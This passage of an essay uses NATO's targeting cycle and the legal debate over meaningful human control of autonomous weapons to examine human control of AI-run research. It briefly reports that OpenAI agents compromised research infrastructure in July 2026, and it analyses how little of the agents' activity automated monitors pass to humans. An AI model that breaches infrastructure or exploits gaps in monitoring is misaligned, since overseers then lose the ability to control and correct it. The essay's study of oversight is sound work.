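# Spreading human control across the stages of automated research: the military targeting cycle as a model

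## What it means to control a process that no one watches from end to end

In automated research, AI agents do most of the work between setting a question and reporting a result. These research agents write code, run experiments, read the output, choose what to try next and write up what they found. The best documented programmes are at AI companies, where agents help develop the next generation of models. The companies say that people direct this work. But nobody follows it from end to end, so it is not obvious what the direction consists of or how an outsider could check it.

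Armed forces have faced a version of this problem for longer. Many people contribute to a modern air strike, most of them never see the target, and the pilot who releases the bomb may know little about the target. Diplomats, lawyers and campaigners have argued for over a decade about what makes such a strike a human decision. One side holds that people control a strike through planning, legal review and standing limits as well as at the moment of firing. If that is right, an institution might control research similarly, through decisions about what to fund, permit, accept and publish.

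### A phrase with an open meaning

The central term in the military debate is "meaningful human control", the requirement that people, and not only machines, determine the use of force in an informed way that someone can answer for. Its exact content is disputed. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on the harm weapons do, introduced the phrase in 2013. It spread through talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a person choosing it. States began these talks in 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers.

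In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for the UN meeting of April 2016, Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes traced the idea of meaningful human control to two premises. One is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The other is that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, without clearly understanding what is going on, does not control the strike in any substantive sense.

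Many arrangements fall between those two failures, and the premises do not settle how close in time or distance the person must be, or whether the control applies to the weapon itself or to the whole situation in which someone uses it. According to Roff and Moyes, this openness was deliberate, since it gave states with different interests something to discuss and perhaps agree on. On their account, the word "meaningful" mostly signals that the concept still has to be defined. Other phrases also circulated, such as "appropriate levels of human judgment". Merel Ekelhof (2019) pointed out the drawback in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, writing that the concept caught on at once, although "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice".

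Roff and Moyes did try to give it content, and they began with technology in general before they turned to weapons, which makes their list easier to carry over to research. People have more control over a technology, they proposed, when

- it is predictable, reliable and transparent enough for an operator to find out why it did something;
- the user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the setting in which it will work;
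- a person acts while that information is still relevant, and someone or something can intervene in time;
- identifiable people answer for what happens, to a known standard.

How much of each is enough they left to political decision.

### The person who fires, or the organisation behind the strike

There are two competing views about where control has to be exercised. The first, a version of which Roff and Moyes defend, is that the person who directs the individual attack must exercise it. They read the law of war as requiring human judgement about each attack, and rely in particular on the Geneva Conventions' rule that those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must take care to spare civilians. In their view, a general who approves a campaign does not thereby control each strike in it, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. They also want control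 before and after the fighting, through the design of weapons and the punishment of wrongdoing, but they deny that this can replace judgement about the particular attack.

The second answer is that control lies with the organisation that planned, reviewed and limited the strike. Ekelhof set out this answer in *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 post on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, drawing on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. Her example is an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain, with satellite-guided bombs. The pilot does not see the target, gather intelligence about it or analyse the law during the mission. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already examined and approved the target, and the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bombs. If the pilot had to exercise control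 personally, an ordinary strike from a crewed aircraft might fail the test that diplomats were drafting for autonomous weapons.

Ekelhof concluded that control is better described as distributed, meaning that several people exercise it at several stages and none of them decides everything. Releasing the weapon is one stage of the targeting cycle, a repeated process that runs from a commander's objectives to the assessment of the strike. Critics reply that describing control this way can overstate how much of it an organisation has.

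The two camps disagree about how much control an earlier decision gives people over what happens later. In the F-16 case it gives them a lot, because the people who approved the target had examined that particular compound and had an estimate of the damage to its surroundings. If they had approved only a type of target or an area to patrol, the pilot's ignorance would matter far more. Roff and Moyes worry about a shift towards such broad approvals. The law does not fix how large an "attack" is, and if the term stretches to cover many targets over a wide area and a long time, the commander who authorises it can predict less of what will happen. The same problem arises in research. A person can approve one experiment or a year's programme, but someone approving a single experiment knows much more about what the agents will do.

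### How far automated research has gone

AI systems quickly learned some of the component skills of research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. It cites a benchmark in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the test's ceiling fifteen months later. The benchmark measures what a model can do on a set task, not how much research companies actually hand over to AI. Most of the evidence on that comes from the companies.

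In *Research acceleration*, dated 6 September 2026, OpenAI said that it now had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. But over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

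OpenAI calls these measurements preliminary. An AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded, and only where it could find a clear outcome. "Researcher" covers anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The company also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce. This is weak evidence about who decides, because agents could have a large say in the direction of research and write very little about it. A decision to drop one line of work for another fits in a sentence, even though it may lead to thousands of lines of code.

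*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published on 17 September, grades the company's own AI research and development on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research institute. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at least collaborative. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

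The 26% figure is also self-reported. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The definition of AL4 matters as much for control as the percentage does. In about a quarter of the measured work, people now only write a prompt at the start and supervise after that, and the AL4 grade does not record what the supervisor looked at.

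Newer evidence comes from outside the company, though not independently of it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying it was told that the gain came primarily from AI assisting people, with signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

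The Indian Express overstated this finding in saying that human researchers remained in control of the process. People can do much of the thinking in a research programme and still have no point at which any of them could halt a bad line of work. In a companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

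METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. The assessment is still worth more than a company's word because people outside the company saw the data, but the public has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

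### More steps than anyone can read

OpenAI's ratio works out at about 25 hours of agent activity for each eight-hour day of human work. A researcher who spent the whole day watching one agent at a time would miss two-thirds of that activity. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that the company's systems analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. Reading a billion decisions at ten seconds each would take 2.8 million hours, a month of full-time work for some 17,000 people.

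Anthropic therefore automates most of its monitoring. One system checks every action before the agent can carry it out, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a human each week, or one in 2,000. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per thousand are flagged. If that figure covers the same transcripts, people see roughly one in every one to two million. An overseer cannot tell from that ratio alone whether the filter is excellent or poor.

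Where people still read the output, they slow the rest of the process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produced more code. A company under competitive pressure has a motive to shorten its slowest step, which here is human review.

This is why overseers turn to what happens before and after the agents' work. A single decision beforehand about which project to start, or what the agents may access, governs every later step. Afterward, someone can examine the result, which is far shorter than the process that produced it, before anyone relies on it. Early decisions have to rest on a forecast. Someone who decides later knows more but can no longer undo anything the agents did to other systems. OpenAI's description of the human role fits this pattern, with people choosing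 the priorities, picking out the ideas and results that deserve more work, and deciding whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

Control, oversight and accountability are different things, though company statements often conflate them. People control a process when they have the power to determine what it does, including to stop it, and know enough to foresee the effects. Oversight is the examination of a process, during or after the event, by someone who may or may not be able to change it. Accountability means that identifiable people answer for what a process did and bear the consequences. Roff and Moyes point out that accountability comes after the fact but also has an effect beforehand, because people who expect to answer for an outcome take more care over it.

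An incident at OpenAI shows the difference between control, oversight and accountability. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service that ran its training environments, and later restored it with tighter restrictions. The shutdown was a late act of control, and OpenAI improved its oversight by extending its monitoring. Neither step establishes who had approved the original environments, what that person understood about the risk, or what they would have to answer for.

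Distributed control has to be exercised at specific points. One such point is a gate, where a named person or body can refuse to let the work continue. A funding committee's decision on a project is a gate, and so is an editor's decision on a paper. Anthropic's automated monitor can block an action, but it is not a gate in this sense because it applies limits that people set earlier. Any human control it provides depends on how people choose those limits and how well they know whether the monitor enforces them. The military argument leads to a practical question for anyone who has to design or judge such a system: which decisions, made by whom and on what information, would let an institution say that it controls this research?

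## How control is spread through the targeting cycle

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), the current edition of its manual for commanders and their staffs, divides the targeting cycle into six phases. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, went through earlier editions phase by phase to show where the law applies, and Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, did the same to show where people make the decisions that matter. The phases form a loop, and staffs often work on several at once or return to an earlier one when circumstances change.

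Before the targeting cycle begins, the North Atlantic Council, a political body on which all member governments sit, decides whether NATO will intervene and sets the aims and limits of the campaign. It also approves "target sets", which are broad categories such as ground forces, military leadership, electric power or transport. A commander who wants to attack something outside these sets has to ask the Council first. A set may contain civilian installations, but forces may attack one only if it counts as a military objective, meaning that it contributes effectively to military action and that destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage. The Council can rule out a whole class of targets by withholding a target set, but it decides little about individual buildings.

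### From objectives to an approved list

In phase 1 the joint force commander, the officer responsible for the campaign, turns the Council's guidance into military objectives. The commander then works with the commanders of the land, sea, air and special forces to turn these into concrete tasks. They work from the political guidance, the legal mandate and any restrictions on civilian harm. They can already rule out some actions at this stage, because forces may seek to "destroy" only military objectives, though they may also seek to "inform" civilians. They pass the tasks and limits to the next phase, along with the measures that assessors will later use to judge success. Anyone should then be able to trace a proposed target back to an objective. Ekelhof reports that the guidance is often vague, and she quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that staff absorbed in daily detail can slide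 into "blind target servicing".

Target development, phase 2, is one of the longest phases and involves several levels of command. The first of its five functions, which overlap in practice, is analysis. Specialists study the enemy's air defences, supplies or leadership as connected systems and look for the points where an attack would do most for the commander's aims. This can take many months. Ekelhof gives the example of an oil refinery, where a bomb in the wrong place might start a fire that endangers people nearby and ruins a plant the attackers may later have to pay for. Disabling the refinery without explosives takes expertise in both refineries and non-lethal methods, and NATO has few specialists in non-lethal methods. The work should begin in peacetime, but preparing targets in a country before any war with it is politically awkward. In the Balkans, in Libya in 2011 and at the start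 of the campaign against Islamic State, NATO members overestimated how many targets they could prepare and ran out within days or weeks.

During vetting, staff check whether the intelligence is correct and whether the target does for the enemy what the analysts think it does. They have to keep checking, because insurgents may use a hospital as a command centre one week and leave it to the local population the next.

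In validation, reviewers assume that a target's description is right and ask whether forces should attack it. They consider whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war, whether the target is politically or culturally sensitive, and what would happen if forces left it alone. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, the law requires forces to choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. The reviewers also apply the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when, where and against what force may be used without further permission. These rules can forbid an attack that the law would allow, and in a coalition each nation may add its own restrictions. Finally, the reviewers check the proposed attack against other operations in the area to keep friendly forces out of its path.

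*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), which follows the 2021 edition, explains that a target stays on a candidate list until it passes this review. It then goes on the joint target list, a restricted list or a no-strike list. Being on the joint target list does not permit an attack on the target. The land, air, maritime and special forces commands must still nominate targets from the list, which is the fourth function, and a further review ranks them.

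In that review, called prioritisation, staff from different commands go over each target several times in a working group, then present it to a coordination board. The board typically includes legal and political advisers, representatives of the nations and of each force, and the commander. The chief targeteer, the legal adviser and the director of operations brief the commander, who approves each target, rejects it or suspends it, for instance because there is too little intelligence. Approved targets go on the joint prioritised target list. This step is a full gate because a named person has a file on a particular target and can refuse it.

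Lawyers have therefore examined the target before anyone has settled on the weapon. The steps do not strictly follow the numbering of the phases, though. The prioritised list already includes a proposed means of attack, lethal or non-lethal, and according to Sari, expected civilian harm is assessed before a target is added to that list.

### From the list to the strike

In phase 3, specialists match means to targets. They work out which weapon would have the desired effect, how many would be needed and whether jamming or another non-lethal method would do instead, a task they call weaponeering. They also estimate collateral damage, the unintended harm to civilians and civilian property. The commander needs this estimate for the legal test of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.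 Ekelhof stresses that it is only an estimate. Staff can reject a weapon for a given target without dropping the target, or they can attach precautions to the weapon's use. Software has long done part of this work. One program calculates how effective a weapon is likely to be, and another estimates collateral damage.

In phase 4 the commander gives final approval, pairs weapons with targets and assigns each target to a force. Roorda describes this as a conscious decision to use a particular capability on a particular target, but adds that staffs often choose targets to suit the weapons they have, because weapons are scarce. The order includes every restriction from the earlier phases. A commander who doubts that a unit can meet its legal obligations can impose stricter restrictions.

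In phase 5, the assigned unit repeats the whole exercise in finer detail. Its planners consider how civilians move around the area, whether to attack by day or night, from which direction to attack, and how the munition will fragment. The unit's commander approves the mission, and the crew carries it out through a sequence called find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Before attacking, the crew must obtain positive identification by eye, with electronic sensors or by other available means. The law requires them to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be lawful. People can therefore still refuse at this late stage, but the question they face is narrower, because positive identification confirms that the object ahead is the one on the list without reconsidering whether it belonged there.

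Phase 6 is assessment, which feeds back into the commander's objectives. Assessors can see fairly easily whether a bomb hit the right coordinates. It is much harder to judge whether a series of attacks weakened a government in the eyes of its people, because the effect may not show until behaviour changes. It is also much harder to judge whether an attack was lawful, because civilian harm is not always visible from the air and finding it may take an investigation on the ground.

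### Selection as a series of filters

Sari describes target selection as a series of filters that each reduce the number of candidates. The Council applies the first, political filter by deciding which target sets staff may develop. Within those sets, staff apply operational criteria (how much the target contributes to the enemy's ability to fight), intelligence criteria (whether enough is known about it) and legal criteria, which recur throughout the process. They also consider whether an attack would fit the alliance's public messaging, and carry out a gender analysis. Certain sensitive targets need additional approval at the strategic or national level.

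On this account, target selection is spread across several stages. The Council selects when it approves a set of targets, an analyst when discarding a poor lead, and a pilot when turning back because the target cannot be identified. This is the most exact description of distributed control in the military literature used here, because it states what each stage tests. One weakness is that the filters are not fully independent, and more filters give more protection only if some of them can catch what the others miss. A lawyer on the coordination board depends largely on a description written by intelligence staff, so a false description that gets through vetting may well get through the legal filter too.

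Targeting depends heavily on intelligence. An intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told Ekelhof that intelligence staff do about 85 to 90 percent of targeting. Ekelhof does not vouch for the figure, but she concludes that diplomats have been looking for autonomy in the wrong place. Software that selects or labels the images an analyst sees can shape the target list without being connected to a weapon. When she wrote, analysts could process only 10 to 15 percent of the video from military drones, and the Pentagon had set up Project Maven to automate part of the job. Sari finds that armed forces now use automated tools at every stage of target selection, although no existing system runs the entire process. People sometimes still make an open decision with the software's help, but sometimes they only confirm what it proposes. The same can happen in a research programme whose committees base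 their decisions on summaries written by agents.

### When there is no time for the full process

All of this describes deliberate targeting, in which people know about, examine and approve the target in advance. Dynamic targeting is a shortened procedure for targets found too late for that. Some of these targets were known but not located, some were identified but left out of the plan, and some were unexpected. The steps are largely the same, but staff apply the criteria faster and less formally. According to US joint doctrine, which Sari quotes, they may know less detail about such a target when they attack it.

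Roorda explains the difference by what people have approved. Staff have developed some specific targets, such as a particular enemy vehicle at a particular place, far enough to nominate them. Commanders have also selected whole sets of targets, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type, in which no individual vehicle has yet been through the process. To attack one of those vehicles, forces must first gather more information and get approval from someone with engagement authority. Dynamic targeting therefore still requires a person's approval, but that person has less time and less information.

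Neither procedure covers soldiers firing when they meet the enemy directly or defend themselves. They do not need approval for each shot, and no board has considered the target. Roorda and Ekelhof both set these situations aside. That is reasonable in a study of targeting, but the six phases therefore cover only part of the force that an army uses.

### A bomb through cloud

Ekelhof's post for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes an F-16 mission. The mission is an example of deliberate targeting, so it shows distributed control where preparation is most thorough. Before take-off, the pilot receives a package with a description of the military compound, its coordinates, the exact point to hit, a recommended weapon and a weather forecast of cloud and heavy rain. The package also estimates that collateral damage will be low, provided that the pilot takes the precautions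 already laid down.

In the air, the pilot goes through the sequence from find to assess, but most of the steps involve less work than usual. To find the target, the pilot flies towards coordinates already in the aircraft's computer until the bomb is within range. A crew would normally fix the target by confirming it with sensors, but the weather prevents this, so the pilot relies on the aircraft's systems, the bomb's guidance and other people's earlier validation of the target. Tracking takes no effort because the compound does not move. In the target step, a crew would normally weigh the law and the danger to civilians, but here the pilot only has to check that the coordinates, impact angle and impact speed are loaded. Since the risk of collateral damage is low, the pilot may well have permission to strike without calling headquarters again.

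The computer then suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself using satellite navigation. Afterwards the pilot can report little more than that the bomb hit, so others have to collect the evidence for a proper damage assessment.

Ekelhof describes two possible answers to whether the pilot controls this strike. One is no, because somebody who presses a switch at a computer's prompt and cannot see the target has not made an informed decision. The other is yes, because the pilot expects a known weapon to have a known effect on a known target. The second answer holds only if the briefing was good enough, so the pilot's act can be informed only because of earlier work by the intelligence staff, the lawyers and the commander. She therefore asks whether the military organisation as a whole ensures control over the critical decisions, and calls the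 control distributed. She does not consider the pilot's part negligible, and notes that pilots may have much more to do with legal compliance in a dynamic mission.

The same case also shows a weakness of the arrangement, which is that the last person in the chain can abort the mission but has almost no independent information for deciding whether to do so. If somebody had recorded the wrong coordinates, a pilot above the clouds would have had little chance of noticing. In a dynamic mission, the pilot may have even less information. Ekelhof writes that pilots then receive only the information they need to attack effectively, and sometimes do not know what type of target they are attacking.

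### What interviews and exercises can establish

Ekelhof had access to targeting that outsiders rarely get. She read doctrine, attended targeting courses and conferences, took part in wargames, and observed exercises and simulations. The fifty-odd practitioners she spoke to came from several countries and included intelligence officers, planners, weapons specialists, operators, commanders and legal advisers. The Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned the research, and the defence ministry cleared the article *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* for publication.

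This method is a good way to find out who does what, because practitioners could tell her where the work departs from doctrine. Her account includes unflattering details, such as vague political guidance, a shortage of prepared targets and incompatible software in different commands. The method provides much weaker evidence of whether the checks work. People who run a process are likely to believe in it, exercises differ from war, and readers cannot question anonymous interviewees. She does not count how many targets the boards turned down, or how often a target passed every review and proved to be wrong. The F-16 mission is a composite of a routine operation, assembled largely from interviews, so it can show that a pilot may have little to decide, but not how reliably the people on the ground get the target right.

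*The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020) turns her account into an infographic, which Ekelhof and Persi Paoli made for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. It shows an iceberg with the use of the weapon as the visible tip and the earlier decisions below the waterline in order, down to the political ones at the bottom. Each decision has its military significance on one side and the applicable law on the other. Legal advisers can take part at any level of command. The Geneva Conventions' First Additional Protocol requires states to make them available, when necessary, to advise commanders at the appropriate level, and UNIDIR notes that their actual role varies with the operation, their training and the military culture. The terms come largely from Western doctrine, although UNIDIR considers the underlying ideas applicable to most major armed forces. Like the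 studies it builds on, the infographic leaves out self-defence and direct combat. It also presents all the earlier decisions alike, so readers can't tell whether a board spent a minute or an hour on one.

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* extends the chain further back, to the engineers who choose a system's training data and design its screens, and follows it through commanders to operators. It suggests that operators may in some ways have the least control, since they get tired, trust the machine too readily and may have to react faster than people can. It also warns against assuming that people have control just because there are many points where they could exercise it, and argues that states should specify who makes which judgement and when.

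### The decision after which nothing can be undone

Roorda reaches a conclusion close to Ekelhof's through a legal argument. Roorda argues that the law requires the effects of an attack to be lawful, whether the weapon's abilities or the way people use it ensures this. A crude weapon can therefore be lawful to use in an empty desert but not in a town. Critics of autonomous weapons often object that no machine can tell a soldier from a civilian or judge whether civilian harm is excessive, but Roorda replies that no rule requires the weapon itself to do either.

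Roorda spreads responsibility unevenly, however. The process culminates in what he calls the central decision, after which people can no longer influence the direct violent effects. For a sniper, this is the pull of the trigger. For a cruise missile that its operators can reprogramme in flight, it comes after launch, when reprogramming stops being feasible. For a machine sent to find and destroy tanks in a certain area, it is the launch, perhaps long before the machine fires. The person who makes this decision must be satisfied that the effects will be lawful, which requires knowing the present situation, how the weapon behaves, what might change before the effect occurs, how good the intelligence is and which rules apply.

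If the person is not satisfied, the decision should wait. Planners can meanwhile reduce the uncertainty by naming more specific targets, shrinking the area, shortening the time between decision and effect, gathering more intelligence, testing the weapon or choosing a different one. Because a sophisticated weapon's behavior is harder to predict, a commander may restrict it more tightly than a simple one, which Roorda calls a paradox.

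This position is more demanding than the claim that many people are involved, because it requires a particular person to know specific things. It also applies well to research, where the point of no return may be the start of an agent's run, if the agent can affect outside systems before anyone reads its output. But Roorda's conclusion that people remain in control depends on the central decision being well informed, and the broad approvals that worried Roff and Moyes would make that less likely. Sari also argues that the legal duty to verify a target cannot be fully met at the time an operator activates such a weapon, because nobody yet knows which object it will attack.

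### What the casualty data show about the trigger

Many delegates at the UN talks believed that civilians would be safe as long as a person made the final decision to fire. CNA (2018), a US centre that analyses military operations, examined how well people had made that decision in combat. About half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan came from misidentification, in which forces attack civilians they have mistaken for fighters. Friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 US casualties (17 percent) in the major combat operations in Iraq in 2003.

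In one of CNA's cases, soldiers in Kunar Province in 2011 attacked girls cutting grass with sickles, mistaking them for gunmen on a ridge from which the soldiers expected an ambush. In another, in Iraq in 2003, a Patriot air defence battery mistook a US Navy jet for a ballistic missile. The operator switched the launchers to their active mode without examining the available track data, and the system fired a few seconds later, killing the pilot. According to CNA, earlier decisions contributed. Planners had placed the battery in that area without setting up protected corridors for returning aircraft. The crews' training gave little weight to comparing their own sensor data with other sources, and an early warning aircraft had identified the jet as friendly.

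CNA also describes an attempt to move judgement to an earlier stage. From 2009 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan put more effort into planning for civilian safety. Planners used surveillance to learn what normal activity looked like in an area, and sometimes positioned snipers in advance so that troops would have less need of artillery or bombs. Soldiers then had fewer decisions to make under pressure. Civilian casualties from the force's operations fell over time, with no apparent loss of military effectiveness. This is the best evidence in the debate that early decisions can change what happens at the end, but new guidance and training were introduced at the same time, and CNA does not separate their effects from those of the planning.

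The case against the trigger pull is incomplete, because casualty records include the times a person fired wrongly but not the times a person looked again and held fire. They therefore cannot show how much harm the final human decision prevents. In CNA's own account of a 2010 attack in Uruzgan, helicopter crews firing on a convoy stopped when they noticed people in brightly coloured clothes of the kind Afghan women wear. There were 23 civilian casualties by then. Analysts watching the drone video had earlier reported that children were present, but nobody told the ground force that had to make the decision. Several of CNA's misidentification cases, including this one, occurred when troops believed they faced an imminent threat and the full targeting cycle had the least opportunity to help.

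CNA's comparison of drones with crewed aircraft suggests that the wider process can make strikes worse as well as better. Drones have excellent cameras and small, precise weapons, yet in Afghanistan their rate of civilian casualty incidents was ten times that of crewed aircraft. CNA attributes the difference to the process around the drones, including a complicated command structure and poor exchange of information, but cautions that the finding is specific to one period and setting.

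### Spread out, and good enough

Doctrine, Ekelhof's fieldwork and CNA's cases all support the claim that control over a strike is spread across many people and stages, and none of the works discussed here gives reason to doubt it for planned attacks by Western forces. This is easily confused with a second claim, that spreading control in this way is enough for an organisation which has all the stages to say that its people control the result. Testing the second claim would require figures on how many targets the boards refuse, how much of each file the reviewers read, and how often a mistaken target survives every filter, which these studies do not supply.

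Ekelhof, CNA and Roorda are mostly careful not to claim that spreading human control across the targeting cycle is sufficient. Ekelhof calls the targeting process imperfect and says its complexity makes mistakes inevitable. She argues that spreading decisions out gives people more chances to catch an error, but that each person in the chain also limits what the next can decide. If new technology shifts tasks around carelessly, nobody may be accountable for the outcome. CNA would prefer diplomats to focus on preventing mistaken attacks rather than on human control itself. Roorda comes closest to claiming sufficiency, but he says only that weapons that find their own targets may be lawful in many situations if the state follows steps like NATO's and people still make the critical decisions in light of the circumstances at the time.

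## Where the military account overstates control

Under the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, commanders exercise meaningful control over an autonomous weapon when they plan its use, and nobody has to supervise the weapon after launch. Ekelhof and Roorda mostly avoid taking this position. The name comes from picturing control as a loop of decisions with a person inside it, which the Dutch approach widens to include the planning staff.

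Amoroso and Tamburrini call this overly permissive in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Planners can decide a lot in advance about targets they already know of and can map with reasonable certainty, but little about targets that turn up later, which are left to dynamic targeting. The problem is worst with loitering weapons, which circle an area in search of something to attack, because the conditions that justified the launch may no longer hold when they strike. The state owes civilians in the area a duty of care, but under the wider loop none of its agents can still influence what happens to them.

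Amoroso and Tamburrini would fix the human role case by case, on a scale they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

- L1: a person selects the target and starts the attack.
- L2: a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
- L3: a program selects the target and a person must approve the attack.
- L4: a program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can abort.
- L5: a program selects and attacks alone, following goals that people set at the planning stage or on activation.

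L1 and L2 would be the rule, and states would have to agree on every exception. L4 would be acceptable only for defences against incoming shells and rockets, and L5 would not count as meaningful control. L3 would be enough for targets known in advance, because people have already made the targeting decision and the operator only has to confirm that no change on the battlefield affects the decision's lawfulness. This concedes something to the planning account, but not much, because somebody still has to know the present state of the target. The F-16 pilot above the clouds did not know it, so by this standard another person would have had to be watching the compound.

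Defenders of the planning account can answer that planners could shrink the area and shorten the time until they leave little to chance, as Roorda recommends. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this up to a point. They attribute every hit to the operator when the operator fires a salvo at one particular line of enemy tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. They make no such attribution when the British Brimstone missile searches a "kill box" for targets, because the missile then determines which objects it hits, even though the operator must be fairly sure that the box contains some targets. An early Brimstone that worked only this way did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that a person could guide by laser.

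Both sides therefore agree that a tight enough plan can give people control, but they disagree about how tight it has to be. The objection is also weaker against present practice than against the Dutch position, because a person normally still has to approve an attack on a target of opportunity.

### A class of targets and the object on the sensor

Sari bases a related objection on the wording of the First Additional Protocol, which requires planners and commanders to take every practicable step to check that "the objectives to be attacked" are military ones. Sari reads this as a duty to check particular objects. Rocket launchers as a class are lawful targets, but a commander can know this without knowing whether the shape on a sensor is a launcher or a lorry.

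He divides verification into four tasks. Someone has to gather information about the object, assess how reliable that information is, decide whether the law permits an attack on the object, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the one examined in the first three tasks, which he calls individuation. In deliberate targeting, headquarters staff do most of the first three tasks, but they work from a file, sometimes weeks before the strike. The duty is complete only when the crew positively identifies the object itself.

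Several military manuals treat approvals as temporary for the same reason. The British manual requires forces to keep reviewing their target lists, because a building may stop being a military objective once the headquarters inside it has moved. The Danish and Norwegian manuals make clear that putting a target on an approved list does not fulfil the duty.

A weapon that finds its own targets breaks this sequence. Sari's simpler example is modelled on the Harpy, an Israeli munition that flies to a set area, searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match. Before launch, people have decided that such radars are lawful targets, built the library and set how close a match must be. They cannot confirm which radar the munition will hit, because it has not found one yet. The munition performs that step, but it does only a modest part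 of the verification, because the emission that reveals the radar also places it in the approved class. Sari contrasts this with a munition that recognises several kinds of vehicle from camera images. It relies on learned visual features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones, so the decision made before launch determines less about what it will strike.

Other legal duties depend on verification, including the proportionality test, which weighs civilian harm against military advantage. Nobody can do this without knowing what the target is and what surrounds it, so the test is also unfinished at launch. Sari sees three ways to complete it. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person, which slows the attack. It can make the assessment itself, although current systems are not sophisticated enough. Or it can break off the attack whenever civilians or their property might be at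 risk, which makes it much less useful.

The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) starts from the same fact, that users do not know which object will trigger a strike, but reaches the opposite conclusion. The ICRC holds that only people may judge whether an attack is lawful. Because no person intervenes after activation, it argues, users must make the whole judgement beforehand. That judgement must cover every strike the weapon could carry out, across the entire area and for as long as it is active, and allow for changes that users can reasonably foresee.

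The ICRC thinks people can do this only under strict limits on the kind of target, the area, the duration and the presence of civilians. It accepts targets such as radars and warships, which are military by nature. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, which may change between activation and strike. The ICRC would ban weapons that target people directly, and weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand and predict.

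Sari replies that if only people may verify a target, and they cannot finish doing so before activation, then no weapon that selects its own targets could ever be lawful. The ICRC does not claim that, so it would have to accept that a machine may do some of the legal work. Sari thinks the law allows this, and even allows a machine to do all of it, if the machine is reliable enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians.

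The ICRC's best answer is that people can judge a strike in advance without knowing exactly which object it will hit. If the only vessels in a stretch of open sea are enemy warships, a commander can know that any strike on a vessel there will hit a military objective. That remains true only while no other vessel enters, so somebody has to keep checking. Sari's argument also helps advocates of human control less than it may seem to, because he shows that an early approval leaves part of the work undone but is willing to let a machine finish it. The law is unsettled, and lawyers disagree even about whether an "attack" by such a weapon begins when someone activates it or when it selects a target.

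### When software prepares the decision

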